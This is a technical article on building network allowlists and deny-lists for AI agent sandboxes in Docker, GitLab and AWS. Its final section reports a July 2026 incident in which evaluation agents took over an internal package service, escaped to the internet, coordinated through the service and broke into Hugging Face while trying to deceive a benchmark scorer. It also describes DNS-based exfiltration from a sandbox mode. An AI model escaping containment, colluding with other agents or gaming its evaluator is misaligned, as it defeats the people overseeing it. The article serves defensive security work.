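Sandboxes on a developer's own machine start from a single preset instead. Docker's *Local policy* describes a third preset, Locked Down, which has no allow rules. But the kit that sets up a particular agent can include its own network rules, and these still apply under Locked Down because a preset isn't a deny rule. If a kit allows a telemetry host, the developer has to deny that host by name to block it.

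### Merged lists and separate layers

Suppose a platform team writes an allowlist A₁ and a deny-list T₁, and a project team writes A₂ and T₂. If a product merges the lists, a host needs an entry in only one of the allowlists, and an entry in either deny-list blocks it. With deny-overrides and default deny, the permitted set is:

(A₁ ∪ A₂) \ (T₁ ∪ T₂)

The teams could instead enforce their lists in two separate layers, such as a proxy for the project and a firewall for the company. The platform team's layer lets through A₁ minus T₁, and the project's layer lets through A₂ minus T₂. A request has to pass both, so its host must be in both allowlists and in neither deny-list:

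(A₁ \ T₁) ∩ (A₂ \ T₂) = (A₁ ∩ A₂) \ (T₁ ∪ T₂)

The table applies both formulas to six hosts. The platform team copied a Datadog host from a vendor's documentation and then denied it, while the project team copied the same entry and left it in place.

| Host | A₁ | T₁ | A₂ | T₂ | Merged lists | Separate layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| registry.npmjs.org | yes | no | yes | no | Permitted | Permitted |
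| pypi.org | yes | no | no | no | Permitted | Refused |
| tracker.example | no | no | yes | no | Permitted | Refused |
| http-intake.logs.datadoghq.com | yes | yes | yes | no | Refused | Refused |
| o1158394.ingest.us.sentry.io | yes | no | no | yes | Refused | Refused |
| paste.example | no | no | no | no | Refused | Refused |

Deny entries have the same effect in both arrangements. The results differ only for hosts on exactly one allowlist and no deny-list, here pypi.org and tracker.example. Merging lets the project use its issue tracker without asking the platform team, but also lets any author allow a host for everyone. With separate layers, any author can block a host by forgetting to list it.

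Merging goes wrong if each team removes its denied hosts from its own allowlist and hands over only the result. The combined policy is then:

(A₁ \ T₁) ∪ (A₂ \ T₂)

In the example, this permits both telemetry hosts. The project's allowlist brings back the Datadog host, and the platform team's brings back the Sentry host. Teams that merge their lists therefore have to share their deny-lists as well as their cleaned-up allowlists.

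The order of separate layers doesn't change which hosts are permitted, because the intersection of two sets is the same in either order. The platform team's layer blocks tracker.example whether it comes before or after the project's layer, which allows it. The order does change which layer logs some refusals. Both layers would refuse paste.example, but only the first receives the request and records it. An operator who wants a full list of refused hosts has to read both logs.

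This holds only if each layer evaluates the same request independently. A proxy can break that condition by opening its own connection to the destination. A filter placed before the proxy inspects the connection from the agent's program to the proxy, while a filter placed after it inspects the connection from the proxy to the destination. If the filter's rules depend on the program or the address, swapping the filter and the proxy can change what gets through.

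### Docker's rules for organisations

A company can limit who has the power to grant access. Under Docker's *Organization policies*, once a company enforces a policy for a developer, only the company's allow rules grant access. Docker ignores allow rules from the developer and from kits, but it still applies deny rules from every source. If O is the company's combined allowlist, the developer's sandboxes can reach:

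O \ (T of the company ∪ T of the developer ∪ T of the kit)

A developer can therefore block a kit's telemetry without asking anyone, but can't add a host.

A company policy can cover everyone or only certain teams, and Docker merges all the policies that apply to a person. In Docker's example, a policy for the Data team allows packages.example.com and paste.example.com, while a company-wide policy denies paste.example.com. Only members of the Data team can reach the package host, and nobody can reach the paste site, even though the team's policy allows it. A security team can therefore ban a host throughout the company without reading every team's list. Policy changes reach developers' machines within five minutes, which is useful when a vendor moves its telemetry to a new host.

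A policy can also require developers to approve each destination before an agent uses it. If several policies allow a host and any of them requires approval, the developer has to approve it, according to Docker's *Organization network access policies*. As with deny rules, one policy is enough to impose the restriction. For example, if a company-wide policy allows a host outright and a team adds a policy that allows it with approval, members of that team lose direct access, even though the new policy contains only an allow rule. A developer's approval can't override a deny rule or open a host that the company hasn't allowed.

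### GitLab's flexible and strict modes

GitLab hosts code and runs automated jobs on machines called runners. Its Duo Agent Platform also uses runners for agent jobs, which it calls "remote flows". These jobs run in a sandbox that uses Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime, a program that restricts network and file access. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* describes two levels of network settings. An administrator sets a baseline for a whole installation, or an owner sets one for a top-level group on GitLab.com. Each project can then add settings in a file called agent-config.yml.

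The "Allow projects to extend network sandbox settings" checkbox in the baseline determines what the project's file can do. The baseline is in flexible mode when the checkbox is on and strict mode when it is off.

| Setting in the project's file | Flexible mode | Strict mode |
|---|---|---|
| allowed_domains | GitLab adds the entries to the administrator's allowlist | GitLab ignores the entries |
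| denied_domains | GitLab adds the entries to the administrator's deny-list | The same |
| include_recommended_allowed | Replaces the administrator's choice | Can only turn the recommended list off |
| allow_all_unix_sockets | Replaces the administrator's choice | Can only turn socket access off |

The recommended list has about 170 entries, mostly package registries, code hosts and cloud services, and is off by default. Unix sockets connect programs on the same machine. They matter for network policy because the program at the other end may have its own network access, which neither list restricts.

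Some destinations are always on the allowlist, and neither administrators nor projects can remove them:

- localhost, the machine's name for itself
- host.docker.internal, the name a container uses for the machine it runs on
- the domain of the GitLab installation, which on GitLab.com includes gitlab.com and `*.gitlab.com`
- the domain of GitLab's Duo Workflow Service

Let F be these fixed destinations and R the recommended list, if it is on. A₁ and T₁ are now the administrator's lists, and A₂ and T₂ the project's. Assuming that a deny entry beats any allow entry, flexible mode permits:

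(F ∪ R ∪ A₁ ∪ A₂) \ (T₁ ∪ T₂)

This is the formula for merged lists. A project can add any host that the administrator hasn't denied, so leaving a host out of A₁ doesn't stop a project from reaching it. GitLab rejects a bare `*` in either list, so a project can't allow every host with one entry.

GitLab gave projects their own lists so that maintainers could connect flows to outside services, including MCP servers (*Project-level Network Access Control for Remote Flows*). Branch protection and merge approval guard the configuration file against careless or malicious changes. GitLab reads the file only from the project's default branch (*Agent configuration file syntax*), so an agent that edits it on a working branch doesn't widen its own access unless someone merges the change. How much protection this gives depends on whether the project requires a second person to approve merges and whether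 that person notices one new line in the file.

In strict mode A₂ disappears from the formula:

(F ∪ R ∪ A₁) \ (T₁ ∪ T₂)

Either the administrator or the project can also turn R off. The project's file can only remove hosts from this set, through its deny entries or by turning off the recommended list. While the sandbox is running, a project in strict mode can therefore only narrow the administrator's policy.

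This guarantee is inconvenient for projects with unusual needs. Suppose one project tests models that it downloads from huggingface.co, which isn't on the recommended list. Under strict mode, its maintainers can't add the host themselves. They have to ask the administrator to add it to the baseline, which gives every project under that baseline access to it. The administrator could switch to flexible mode instead, but that would let every project add its own hosts. Subgroups inherit the settings of their top-level group, so the administrator can't make an exception for one subgroup either. Docker's team policies handle this case better, because a company can allow a host for only the team that needs it.

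### Denying a recommended or fixed host

GitLab warns that data could leave through hosts on its recommended list. The list includes `s3.amazonaws.com` and `*.s3.amazonaws.com`, which cover storage that any Amazon customer can rent. An administrator who wants the package registries but not the storage can turn the list on and deny those two patterns. GitLab defines `denied_domains` as the domains "the flow cannot access", which implies that deny entries override recommended ones. Claude Code's sandbox also gives deny entries priority. If GitLab's does too, a project that needs one bucket can't re-allow it through `allowed_domains`, even in flexible mode.

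GitLab describes the fixed domains as always allowed, which conflicts with the definition when someone denies one of them. GitLab doesn't document which rule takes precedence. If the allow rule does, the deny entry has no effect; otherwise, the flow may lose its connection to GitLab. The conclusion about strict mode holds either way, since a project's deny entry never adds a host.

It is safer to keep the fixed domains off the deny-list and avoid patterns broad enough to cover them. This matters most on GitLab.com, where `*.gitlab.com` is a fixed entry. An administrator who wants to block one host under gitlab.com should first deny an unimportant subdomain and check whether a flow can still reach it.

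The recommended list probably contains less telemetry than the allowlists in earlier sections. It has no entries for Datadog, Sentry or Statsig, and it lists GitHub's hosts one by one. If GitLab treats a plain name as that host alone, github.com doesn't cover collector.github.com, which receives Copilot's usage data, so the deny-list doesn't need an entry for that host. The list pairs gcr.io with `*.gcr.io`, as if neither covered the other, which is some evidence for this reading. But it also contains www.ubuntu.com beside `*.ubuntu.com`, so some entries may be redundant.

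GitLab also limits the length of each list, to 500 domains for administrators and 1,000 for projects. Large public blocklists therefore don't fit.

### The same entry in different products

Lists also change meaning when copied between products. Both plain names and wildcards match fewer hosts in Docker than in GitHub's workflows.

| Entry | Hosts it matches in Docker | Hosts it matches in GitHub's workflows |
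|---|---|---|
| `example.com` | example.com only | example.com and all its subdomains |
| `*.example.com` | Subdomains one level down, such as api.example.com | example.com and all its subdomains |
| `**.example.com` | Subdomains at any depth, such as v2.api.example.com | GitHub permits only a single wildcard at the start |

Suppose a company blocks Datadog in its GitHub workflows with the deny entry datadoghq.com, then moves the agent to Docker and copies over its allowlist and deny-list. The allowlist contains http-intake.logs.datadoghq.com, copied from a vendor's documentation. In GitHub's workflows, the deny entry covers this host, so the firewall refuses the connection. In Docker, the same entry matches only datadoghq.com itself, so the telemetry gets through.

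An administrator who notices may try to fix the entry by adding an asterisk:

| Deny entry | Access to http-intake.logs.datadoghq.com in GitHub's workflows | In Docker |
|---|---|---|
| `datadoghq.com` | Refused | Permitted |
| `*.datadoghq.com` | Refused | Permitted |
| `**.datadoghq.com` | Not a valid comparison | Refused |
| `http-intake.logs.datadoghq.com` | Refused | Refused |

The single asterisk fails because the host is two levels below datadoghq.com. It would block a host one level below, such as logs.datadoghq.com, so an administrator who tested only with such a host would think the fix had worked.

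Copying in this direction narrows the allowlist too. If the list contains github.com and the agent needs api.github.com, Docker blocks the connection and the task may fail. Copying from Docker to GitHub's workflows broadens both lists, so allow entries may admit telemetry hosts and deny entries may break the agent. Full host names are the safest entries to copy because they mean almost the same thing in both products.

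A correctly written deny entry can still fail if the new product gives allow rules priority. E2B, a company that provides sandboxes for agents, does this. According to E2B's *Internet access*, an address on both lists is reachable. A company that copied its lists there would have to delete the Datadog host from the allowlist to block it. E2B's firewall also accepts a connection before checking whether to block it. A test from inside the sandbox can therefore show a blocked connection as successful, so E2B advises checking for a reply from the destination.

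### Policy algebra and XACML

Researchers in access control studied these combinations long before anyone applied them to AI agents. Bonatti, De Capitani di Vimercati and Samarati (2002), in *An algebra for composing access control policies*, proposed a formal way to combine policies that different authorities write independently. An earlier conference paper on the same algebra, *A Modular Approach to Composing Access Control Policies* (2000), defines a policy as the set of accesses it permits. The paper's operators include three that describe how Docker and GitLab combine lists:

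| Operator | Result |
|---|---|
| Addition, P₁ + P₂ | Accesses that either policy permits |
| Conjunction, P₁ & P₂ | Accesses that both policies permit |
| Subtraction, P₁ − P₂ | Accesses that P₁ permits, without those in P₂ |

In this notation, merging the lists gives (A₁ + A₂) − (T₁ + T₂), and keeping them as separate layers gives (A₁ − T₁) & (A₂ − T₂). The 2000 paper also warns about a case much like Docker's Open and Balanced. A closed policy grants only what it lists, while an open policy grants whatever it doesn't deny. Merging their rules therefore grants everything the open policy doesn't deny, whatever the closed policy contains.

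XACML, an OASIS standard language for access-control policies, names several combining rules, including deny-overrides. If no rule applies to a request, deny-overrides returns "NotApplicable", which is neither a permit nor a deny, so deny-overrides doesn't provide default deny by itself.

XACML has a separate rule for that, called deny-unless-permit, which permits a request if any component permits it and denies everything else. Applied directly to the allowlist A and the deny-list T, it would permit every host in A, including those also in T. To get A minus T, a policy author has to combine the lists with deny-overrides and then apply deny-unless-permit to the result. If a deny rule can't be evaluated because of an error, deny-overrides returns "Indeterminate" even if another rule permits the request, and deny-unless-permit turns that into a refusal.

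XACML also helps explain why the same lists can produce either a union or an intersection. If each author applies default deny before the lists are combined, each policy expressly denies every host it doesn't list, and deny-overrides permits only hosts that both authors allow. If a product instead merges the lists and applies default deny once at the end, one author's permission is enough. Docker does the latter, so a host missing from Balanced has no deny rule against it.

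The order of the entries doesn't affect the result under deny-overrides or its opposite, permit-overrides, in which one permit overrides any denials. Under a third rule, first-applicable, the first matching entry decides, so moving an entry can change the result, as it can in some firewalls. OASIS kept all three rules in its 2024 draft of XACML 4.0.

### For and against deny-overrides

Deny-overrides suits a telemetry deny-list because it lets a security team block a host without checking what every other team has allowed. Under permit-overrides, a project that copied a vendor's host list could cancel the block without knowing it existed. Mistakes are also easier to find under deny-overrides, because a wrong deny entry causes requests to be refused, whereas nothing fails when a block is cancelled.

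The main argument against deny-overrides is that it makes exceptions difficult. Bonatti and colleagues point out that people use denials for two purposes and often confuse them. Some denials are exceptions to a broader permission, such as a deny entry for collector.github.com beside an allow entry for github.com. Others are prohibitions, such as a company-wide ban on a paste site. Deny-overrides treats every denial as a prohibition. If a platform team denies Amazon's storage hosts only to trim GitLab's recommended list, the entry also blocks them for a project that has a good reason to use them.

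The algebra has an overriding operator for such cases. In one of its examples, students need permission from both their tutors and their department to use a university laboratory. Blacklisted students lose that access unless the provost expressly permits it. In symbols, with P₁ as the normal policy, P₂ as the provost's permissions and P₃ as the accesses under the ban:

(P₁ − P₃) + (P₂ & P₃)

P₃ contains only accesses that the normal policy would have granted. The provost can therefore lift the ban for a student but can't admit someone whom the tutors or the department never authorised. Similarly, a security team could lift its own ban on a storage host for one project without letting the project lift the ban itself.

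An administrator can approximate this in Docker by attaching the deny rule to every team except the one that needs the host. This fails for anyone on that team who also belongs to another, because the other team's deny rule still applies. Docker's rules can also match a method and path, so a company may be able to deny only part of a site. In GitLab, the administrator has to delete the deny entry from the baseline and ask the other projects to add it to their own files.

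These workarounds take effort, but that doesn't justify letting allow entries override a telemetry deny-list, because a task seldom needs a host that only collects usage data. A shared deny-list causes few conflicts if it contains only hosts that no team should need. If a denial would only narrow a broad allow entry, it is better to replace that entry with exact host names.

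## Amazon Bedrock AgentCore: name lookups, connection filters and rule order

Under deny-overrides, a telemetry host stays blocked wherever its entry appears in the list. AWS Network Firewall offers two evaluation orders, neither of which is deny-overrides. The same two rules can block a telemetry host under one order and allow it under the other.

AWS recommends this firewall for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents and their tools. The design in AWS's *Control which domains your AI agents can access* covers a web browser, a code interpreter and a runtime that hosts the agent.

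### One request, stage by stage

Suppose an agent uses AgentCore's Code Interpreter to install a Python package from pypi.org. The operator runs the tool in a virtual private cloud (VPC), a private network inside AWS, on a part of the network with no direct internet connection.

The tool first looks up the address of pypi.org through Route 53 Resolver, AWS's name resolver. The basic design has no rules for this step, but AWS recommends adding DNS Firewall, which allows or blocks lookups by domain name. AWS also offers rules that detect lookups likely to carry stolen data, and the operator can set them to block those lookups or only raise an alert.

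The resolver handles names that never reach later stages, because one host name may redirect to another. In an example from AWS, an operator had authorised alexa.amazon.com, but the lookup stopped partway because that name redirects to pitangui.amazon.com, which wasn't authorised. The operator can add the missing name or set DNS Firewall to trust the whole redirect chain. Trusting the chain saves work, but a vendor could then redirect a permitted name to a telemetry host and the resolver wouldn't block it.

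Once the tool has an address, it opens a connection. Route tables send the traffic to a gateway, which replaces the tool's private address with its own, and then to the firewall. The firewall's logs therefore probably can't show which tool made a request. Tracing a request to a tool is even harder in AgentCore Runtime because, according to AWS, agents with the same subnet and security group settings share network interfaces. A company that wants a separate allowlist for each project would have to separate the agents' traffic first.

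The lists work only if routing sends traffic through the firewall, though routing itself doesn't check host names. AWS's example allows all outbound traffic at the tool and leaves filtering to the firewall, so a wrong route could leave the tool's traffic unfiltered. Traffic can also go unfiltered when a company sends several VPCs through one central firewall. By default, the domain rules cover only traffic from the firewall's own VPC, and AWS warns that traffic from the other VPCs bypasses the rules until someone adds those VPCs' address ranges.

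The firewall then reads the server name the client sends during TLS setup, or the Host header if the traffic is unencrypted. AWS's example allowlist has six entries, including `.pypi.org`. An entry with a leading dot covers the domain and all its subdomains, while one without the dot covers only the exact name. One of the six, `.amazonaws.com`, also permits other AWS customers' storage and web endpoints. AWS acknowledges this and suggests private connections to its services instead. AWS separately recommends allowing agents to reach only the specific endpoints they need.

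The default action applies when no rule matches. AWS tells operators not to drop every packet by default, because the client sends the server name only after the connection has opened. The example instead uses "drop established", which lets the connection open and then drops whatever the client sends unless a rule permits it. A test from inside the tool may therefore show a blocked host as connected, as with E2B's firewall. The sample output in AWS's *How do I configure my Network Firewall rules to block or allow* shows a blocked HTTPS request that connects and then stops during the TLS handshake.

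| Stage | What it decides | What it can log | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name lookup with DNS Firewall | Whether the tool gets an address | Lookups that match an alert rule | The connection that follows, or one to an address the tool already has |
| Routing | Whether traffic reaches the firewall | Nothing about host names | Host names and content |
| Server-name check | Whether a rule permits or refuses the host | Refused connections and connection data | Encrypted content, lookups, and whether the server name is true |
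| Default action | What happens to hosts that no rule matches | Refusals, if an alert action is on | Whether the task needed the host |

The brief connection to a refused host is a small gap that AWS warns a sophisticated attacker might exploit. Session holding closes the gap by checking the name before the firewall lets the tool connect to the destination. This feature requires the firewall's decryption feature and, according to AWS's *Document history for Amazon Network Firewall*, doesn't work with a default action called "application drop established". AWS (2026) made a version of that action the default for new policies in June, so an operator who wants session holding has to choose a different default action.

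The June change fixed intermittent connection failures that occurred because the previous default could silently drop legitimate packets from a server to the client. An operator could easily have blamed the allowlist for these failures, but adding hosts to A would not have fixed them.

### Gaps in the logs

AWS says that the firewall's alert log captures blocked connections, but the policy in its AgentCore example may not produce all the entries an operator expects, because it sets only a drop action for unlisted hosts. AWS's troubleshooting guide recommends setting "alert established", which writes the log entry, as well as "drop established". An operator who copies the example should add the alert action and check that a refused request appears in the log.

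Operators also need to log permitted requests to see which entries in A the tools use. AWS advises putting an alert rule before a pass rule so that the firewall logs the traffic it permits.

The example's test script also checks that example.com and twitter.com are blocked, but it counts any error or timeout as a successful block. A site that was down or rejected automated browsers would therefore pass the test. AWS notes that a 403 error usually comes from the destination's bot detection, and tells operators to check the alert log. Over-blocking can be just as hard to recognise from the browser. For instance, pages on docs.aws.amazon.com load some of their content from awsstatic.com and cloudfront.net, so a permitted page may appear incomplete until the operator adds those domains to the allowlist.

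### Pass rules before drop rules

AWS Network Firewall uses Suricata, an open-source inspection engine. A pass rule permits traffic, a drop rule blocks it, a reject rule blocks it and notifies the client, and an alert rule only writes to the log. AWS says that under action order, the engine evaluates all pass rules first, then drop rules, reject rules and alert rules. AWS also explains that priority numbers change the order only among rules with the same action, so a drop rule with priority 1 still comes after every pass rule.

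Under strict order, the engine evaluates rules in the order the operator wrote them, starting with the lowest-numbered rule group and working through each group from top to bottom. The first rule that permits or blocks the traffic determines what happens to it, while an alert rule creates a log entry without ending the evaluation. AWS added strict order in October 2021, almost a year after the firewall's release, and now recommends it.

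GitHub's hosts show the difference. The agent needs github.com and several of its subdomains, and the operator wants to block collector.github.com, which receives Copilot's usage data. In Suricata's syntax, the two rules look like this:

```
pass tls $HOME_NET any -> $EXTERNAL_NET any (tls.sni; dotprefix; content:".github.com"; nocase; endswith; flow:to_server, established; sid:1; rev:1;)
drop tls $HOME_NET any -> $EXTERNAL_NET any (tls.sni; content:"collector.github.com"; startswith; nocase; endswith; flow:to_server, established; sid:2; rev:1;)
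```

The pass rule covers github.com and everything under it, and the drop rule covers only the telemetry host. The table gives the result for a request to collector.github.com:

| Evaluation | Pass rule written first | Drop rule written first |
|---|---|---|
| Action order | Permitted | Permitted |
| Strict order | Permitted | Refused |
| Deny-overrides | Refused | Refused |

Action order amounts to permit-overrides for these two rules. If it also has a final rule that drops all other web traffic, the permitted set is simply A, and the deny-list T does nothing. Without a final drop rule, action order passes unmatched traffic by default, and the tools can reach:

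A ∪ (U \ T)

Here T does block some hosts, but never one that A permits, so it can't narrow a broad allow entry. An operator who has to keep action order can replace `.github.com` with the exact names of the hosts the agent needs.

Strict order gives A minus T if every drop rule for T comes before the pass rules for A, so the deny-list's rule group needs a lower priority number than the allowlist's. This is easy to get wrong when extending AWS's AgentCore example, which gives the allowlist's group priority 1. A telemetry deny-list added as the next group, with priority 2, would block nothing that the allowlist permits.

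Even under strict order, a later rule can sometimes act first. In an AWS example, one rule blocks web requests to a domain and the next passes all TCP traffic on port 80. The firewall processes the TCP connection before the web request inside it, so the pass rule takes effect and the block rule never does. Adding the keyword `flow:to_server` to the pass rule delays it until the firewall can identify the request.

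### What else changes with the order

Rule order also affects default deny. AWS's *Stateful domain list rule groups in Amazon Network Firewall* describes a simpler way to write rules, in which the operator enters domain names and the firewall generates the Suricata rules. Under action order, an allowlist of this kind includes a rule that drops other traffic of the same protocol. Under strict order it doesn't, so the operator also has to select a default drop action. A team that moves its allowlist to strict order to make T work could lose default deny if it forgets this setting.

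Under action order, the automatic drop rule covers only HTTP and HTTPS, and all other traffic passes by default. A tool could still open an SSH connection to a host outside A. Strict order with "drop established" blocks such connections unless a rule permits them.

In August 2026, AWS added counts of how often each rule matches, which make it easier to find a drop rule that never takes effect. AWS (2026) suggests using them to find rules that others make redundant. A count of zero for the collector.github.com drop rule does not necessarily mean that another rule overrides it, because the tools may never have contacted that host. If the operator sends a test request there and only the pass rule's count rises, the drop rule is in the wrong place.

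### A sandbox mode that still resolved names

AgentCore's Code Interpreter also has a Sandbox mode, which restricts outbound connections without requiring operators to set up their own firewall. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms*, Phantom Labs Research reported on March 16, 2026 that code in this mode could still look up public domain names. The researchers showed that code could exchange data with an outside server through these lookups alone, while the environment's status still listed network access as disabled.

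The mode's network restriction failed because it didn't cover name lookups, though users could reasonably have assumed that it covered all outbound traffic. How much an attacker could take depended on the tool's permissions, which were sometimes broad. For example, the default role in AWS's starter toolkit could include read access to every storage bucket in the account and full access to its stored secrets.

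AWS reviewed the research and concluded that the behaviour was intended. It changed the documentation to state that Sandbox mode has limited external network access and allows name lookups, but didn't issue a patch. AWS can fairly call this a design choice, since code that uses permitted AWS services may need to look up their names. However, operators who had trusted the mode to keep data in were still exposed.

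The name "Sandbox" was a poor guide to the effective policy, as "Balanced" is in Docker's product, and in AgentCore the status display was also misleading. The corrected documentation is more informative, but it only describes the product, so an operator who needs to know what a particular tool can reach has to test lookups and connections separately from inside that tool.

Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo advised administrators to list their active Code Interpreter instances and move those with critical data to VPC mode. That is good advice, but a VPC alone doesn't stop DNS lookups. According to AWS, Route 53 Resolver answers queries for public names even if the VPC has no internet gateway, and security groups don't affect this. Moving to a VPC lets the operator use DNS Firewall rules, but someone still has to write them, preferably to block every name not on an allowlist.

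### What the two filters add to each other

A normal web request goes through only if both the name filter and the connection filter allow it. Each filter also covers some traffic that the other misses. The table applies when both filters use the same lists and deny by default, T comes first, and the firewall checks only server names.

| What the tool does | Name filter | Connection filter |
|---|---|---|
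| Looks up a host outside the list and contacts it | Refused | Refused |
| Contacts an unlisted host by address, without a lookup | Not involved | Refused |
| Sends data in lookups of unlisted names | Refused | Not involved |
| Contacts an unlisted host's address under a permitted name | Not involved | Permitted |
| Contacts a host that someone allowed by mistake | Permitted | Permitted |

The cases in the second and third rows are the main reason to use both filters. The name filter can also compensate for a mistake in the firewall's rule order. If a pass rule for `.github.com` overrides the drop rule for the telemetry host `collector.github.com`, a block at the resolver still withholds that host's address. This works only if a broad allow entry in the resolver's own rules doesn't override the block.

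In the last two rows, both filters fail because they depend on the same host name. AWS addressed the false-name problem in October 2026 with an option that compares a connection's address with the resolver's answers. When this option is used with an allowlist that also checks server names, the firewall permits a connection only if the name is on the list and the resolver gave that address for it. AWS notes that features can vary by region, so operators need to check that their region has the option.

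This makes the connection filter less dependent on the name the client sends, but it can't distinguish between services that share an address. In a deny-list, the same option may block too much, because the firewall refuses a connection if either the name or the address matches. If a telemetry host shares an address with a host that the task needs, the firewall could block both.

Comparing names with addresses cannot correct a wrong entry in the list. If an operator builds both filters from one vendor's documentation and leaves a telemetry host in the list, the resolver provides the correct address, the client gives the correct name, and the firewall permits the connection. After the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, OpenAI concluded that security controls must be independent of one another. Two filters that use the same list run on separate software but share the list's errors. For the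 hosts that matter most, the operator can add a control that examines something other than the name. For example, AWS's firewall can decrypt requests and block those containing sensitive data.

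## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: when an allowed service is the way out

Most failures in the earlier cases came from a wrong entry, a gap in coverage or rules in the wrong order. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI got out of a test environment through a service they needed for their work and were allowed to use, then broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face.

### What OpenAI meant to isolate

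The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full ability, so it ran the benchmark without the filters that normally stop them from doing high-risk cyber work. Each agent had its own sandbox, which OpenAI intended to isolate from the internet and from the other agents.

In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) described the environment as highly isolated, with network access only for installing packages. The agents got their packages from Artifactory, a package service made by the company JFrog. OpenAI hosted Artifactory on its own network, and the service downloaded packages from public registries and kept copies. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the service had internet access only for that purpose, and OpenAI had tested the sandbox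 beforehand.

This arrangement is common. For example, a company with its own npm mirror can remove the public registry from Claude Code's allowlist, which makes the list shorter and makes it look safer.

The trouble began well before July, as the dates in OpenAI's technical report show:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents in training runs reach the internet through the package service |
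| June 27 | A monitoring tool reports scanning inside the research network, and staff let the evaluation continue |
| July 4 to 6 | The service fails under heavy agent activity. OpenAI finds that agents have taken it over, rebuilds it and blocks the known vulnerable paths |
| July 7 | Cyber evaluations resume |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt service, using a different flaw |
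| July 11 to 13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| July 19 to 20 | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity, and OpenAI stops the evaluation |

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the package service as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack, which reached 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and four private code repositories.

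Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They were looking for a way to deceive the benchmark's scorer, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. METR took no payment for the investigation. METR and OpenAI agreed on its seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, so the investigation is good evidence of what the agents did but weak evidence of which controls would have stopped them.

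On July 20, OpenAI initially denied all outbound access from the agents' environment. It also blocked the package service there and later removed the service.

### Transitive reach

Transitive reach is the set of destinations that a program can get to through the services it may contact. In this case the chain had three nodes:

```
agent's sandbox  --->  package service  --->  public internet
```

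The agents needed the package service to get packages, and the service needed the internet to fetch them. No rule allowed a sandbox to contact the internet directly, and when an agent tried to on July 9, the network controls blocked it. The agent then reached the internet through the package service.

The effective policy, as calculated in earlier sections, covers only the first arrow. To include the second, let R(s) be the set of destinations that a service s can contact, and let C be the set of services that an agent can use to make requests of its own choosing. The agent's full reach is then:

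(A \ T) ∪ R(s₁) ∪ R(s₂) ∪ …

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the services that are in both A \ T and C. If some of the destinations in R(s) are also services that the agent can use in this way, their destinations have to be added too.

OpenAI's allowlist in effect contained one service, which could contact the whole internet. As long as the service only fetched packages, the agents could reach only that service. Once they could make it send other requests, they could reach the whole internet through it, although the allowlist hadn't changed.

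A service can be in C without having a flaw. For example, an MCP server that fetches any web page on request is in C because of its normal function. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) points out that build machines, hosted sandboxes and tool servers on a network have the same structure.

A shared service also connects its clients to one another. METR found that the permissions needed to install packages were enough for the agents to leave messages, and that the service wasn't explicitly designed to keep its users' activity separate. The sandboxes therefore depended on the package service for isolation from each other as much as for isolation from the internet. Giving each evaluation its own copy of the service would limit this problem.

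### Testing the lists against the event

A documentation-based allowlist for this environment would have included the package service, because the agents couldn't install packages without it. A telemetry deny-list would not have included it, because its purpose is to deliver software. Combining the lists would have changed nothing:

| Layer | What an operator would expect it to cover | Effect on the route the agents used |
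|---|---|---|
| Documentation-based allowlist with default deny | Connections to hosts that the task doesn't need | Permits the package service |
| Telemetry deny-list | Hosts that collect usage data | No entry matches |
| Both lists under deny-overrides | Unneeded hosts and telemetry | Permits the package service |
| Package service | Outside requests, which it should make only for packages | Failed |

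The policy would have been perfect by the two measures in the first section, over-blocking and excess reach, because both count only direct connections. N, the set of hosts the task needs, and A minus T each contain only the package service.

Adding huggingface.co to the deny-list wouldn't have helped either, because a filter at the sandbox checks only the connection to the package service, while the service itself connects to the outside host. To block that host, the operator would also have to apply the deny-list to the service's own traffic.

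Telemetry can create the same kind of route. After the July incident, OpenAI cut back the connections available to its models but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI then had AI agents search for weaknesses, and they found flaws in "almost every one of these services" that gave them limited internet access. A public telemetry deny-list probably wouldn't include a company's internal metrics collector. Turning off telemetry inside a sandbox can protect privacy, and it may also let the operator remove a service that an agent could exploit.

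### GitLab's four measures

GitLab published its advice on August 12, two weeks before OpenAI's technical report. GitLab's account combines flaws that agents exploited at different times, and puts the takeover of the package service within roughly the first half hour of the test. OpenAI's report shows that agents had been getting out through the service since May. The main model in the July attack had been trained during that period, so the half-hour figure is weak evidence of how fast an agent without that training would escape.

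**Limiting the paths a client may use.** A client that installs packages needs only to download files, so GitLab advises blocking its access to the service's administration and configuration functions. This is the same idea as URL path filtering in GitHub's firewall, applied to an internal service.

OpenAI had already tried a limited version of this. On July 5 and 6 it blocked the paths that agents had exploited in June, including one that GitLab later recommended blocking, and restricted the types of request agents could make. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service then failed. About 35 hours later, another attempt succeeded through a separate flaw.

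A rule that permits only the paths needed for downloads would block more than OpenAI's did, but it might still have let the July request through. OpenAI attributes the July access to the part of the service that fetches material from outside repositories, and installing packages depends on that function. Nobody has published a test of such a rule against the July flaw.

**Limiting the service's own egress.** GitLab also advises letting the package service contact only the registries it serves. This narrows the link between the service and the internet. If G is the set of those registries, an agent that takes over the service can reach:

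{p} ∪ G

This is close to what the agent could have reached if the operator had allowed the registries directly, without a package service. The measure also works against undiscovered flaws, which makes it the most valuable of the four for this kind of escape.

The limit has to be enforced outside the service, because an agent with administrator access could change the service's own settings. OpenAI now uses network gateways and separate firewalls, and aims to prevent compromised services from changing their own network boundaries. It also bars high-risk workloads from direct and transitive internet access, apart from a service that supplies cached web content for specific workflows.

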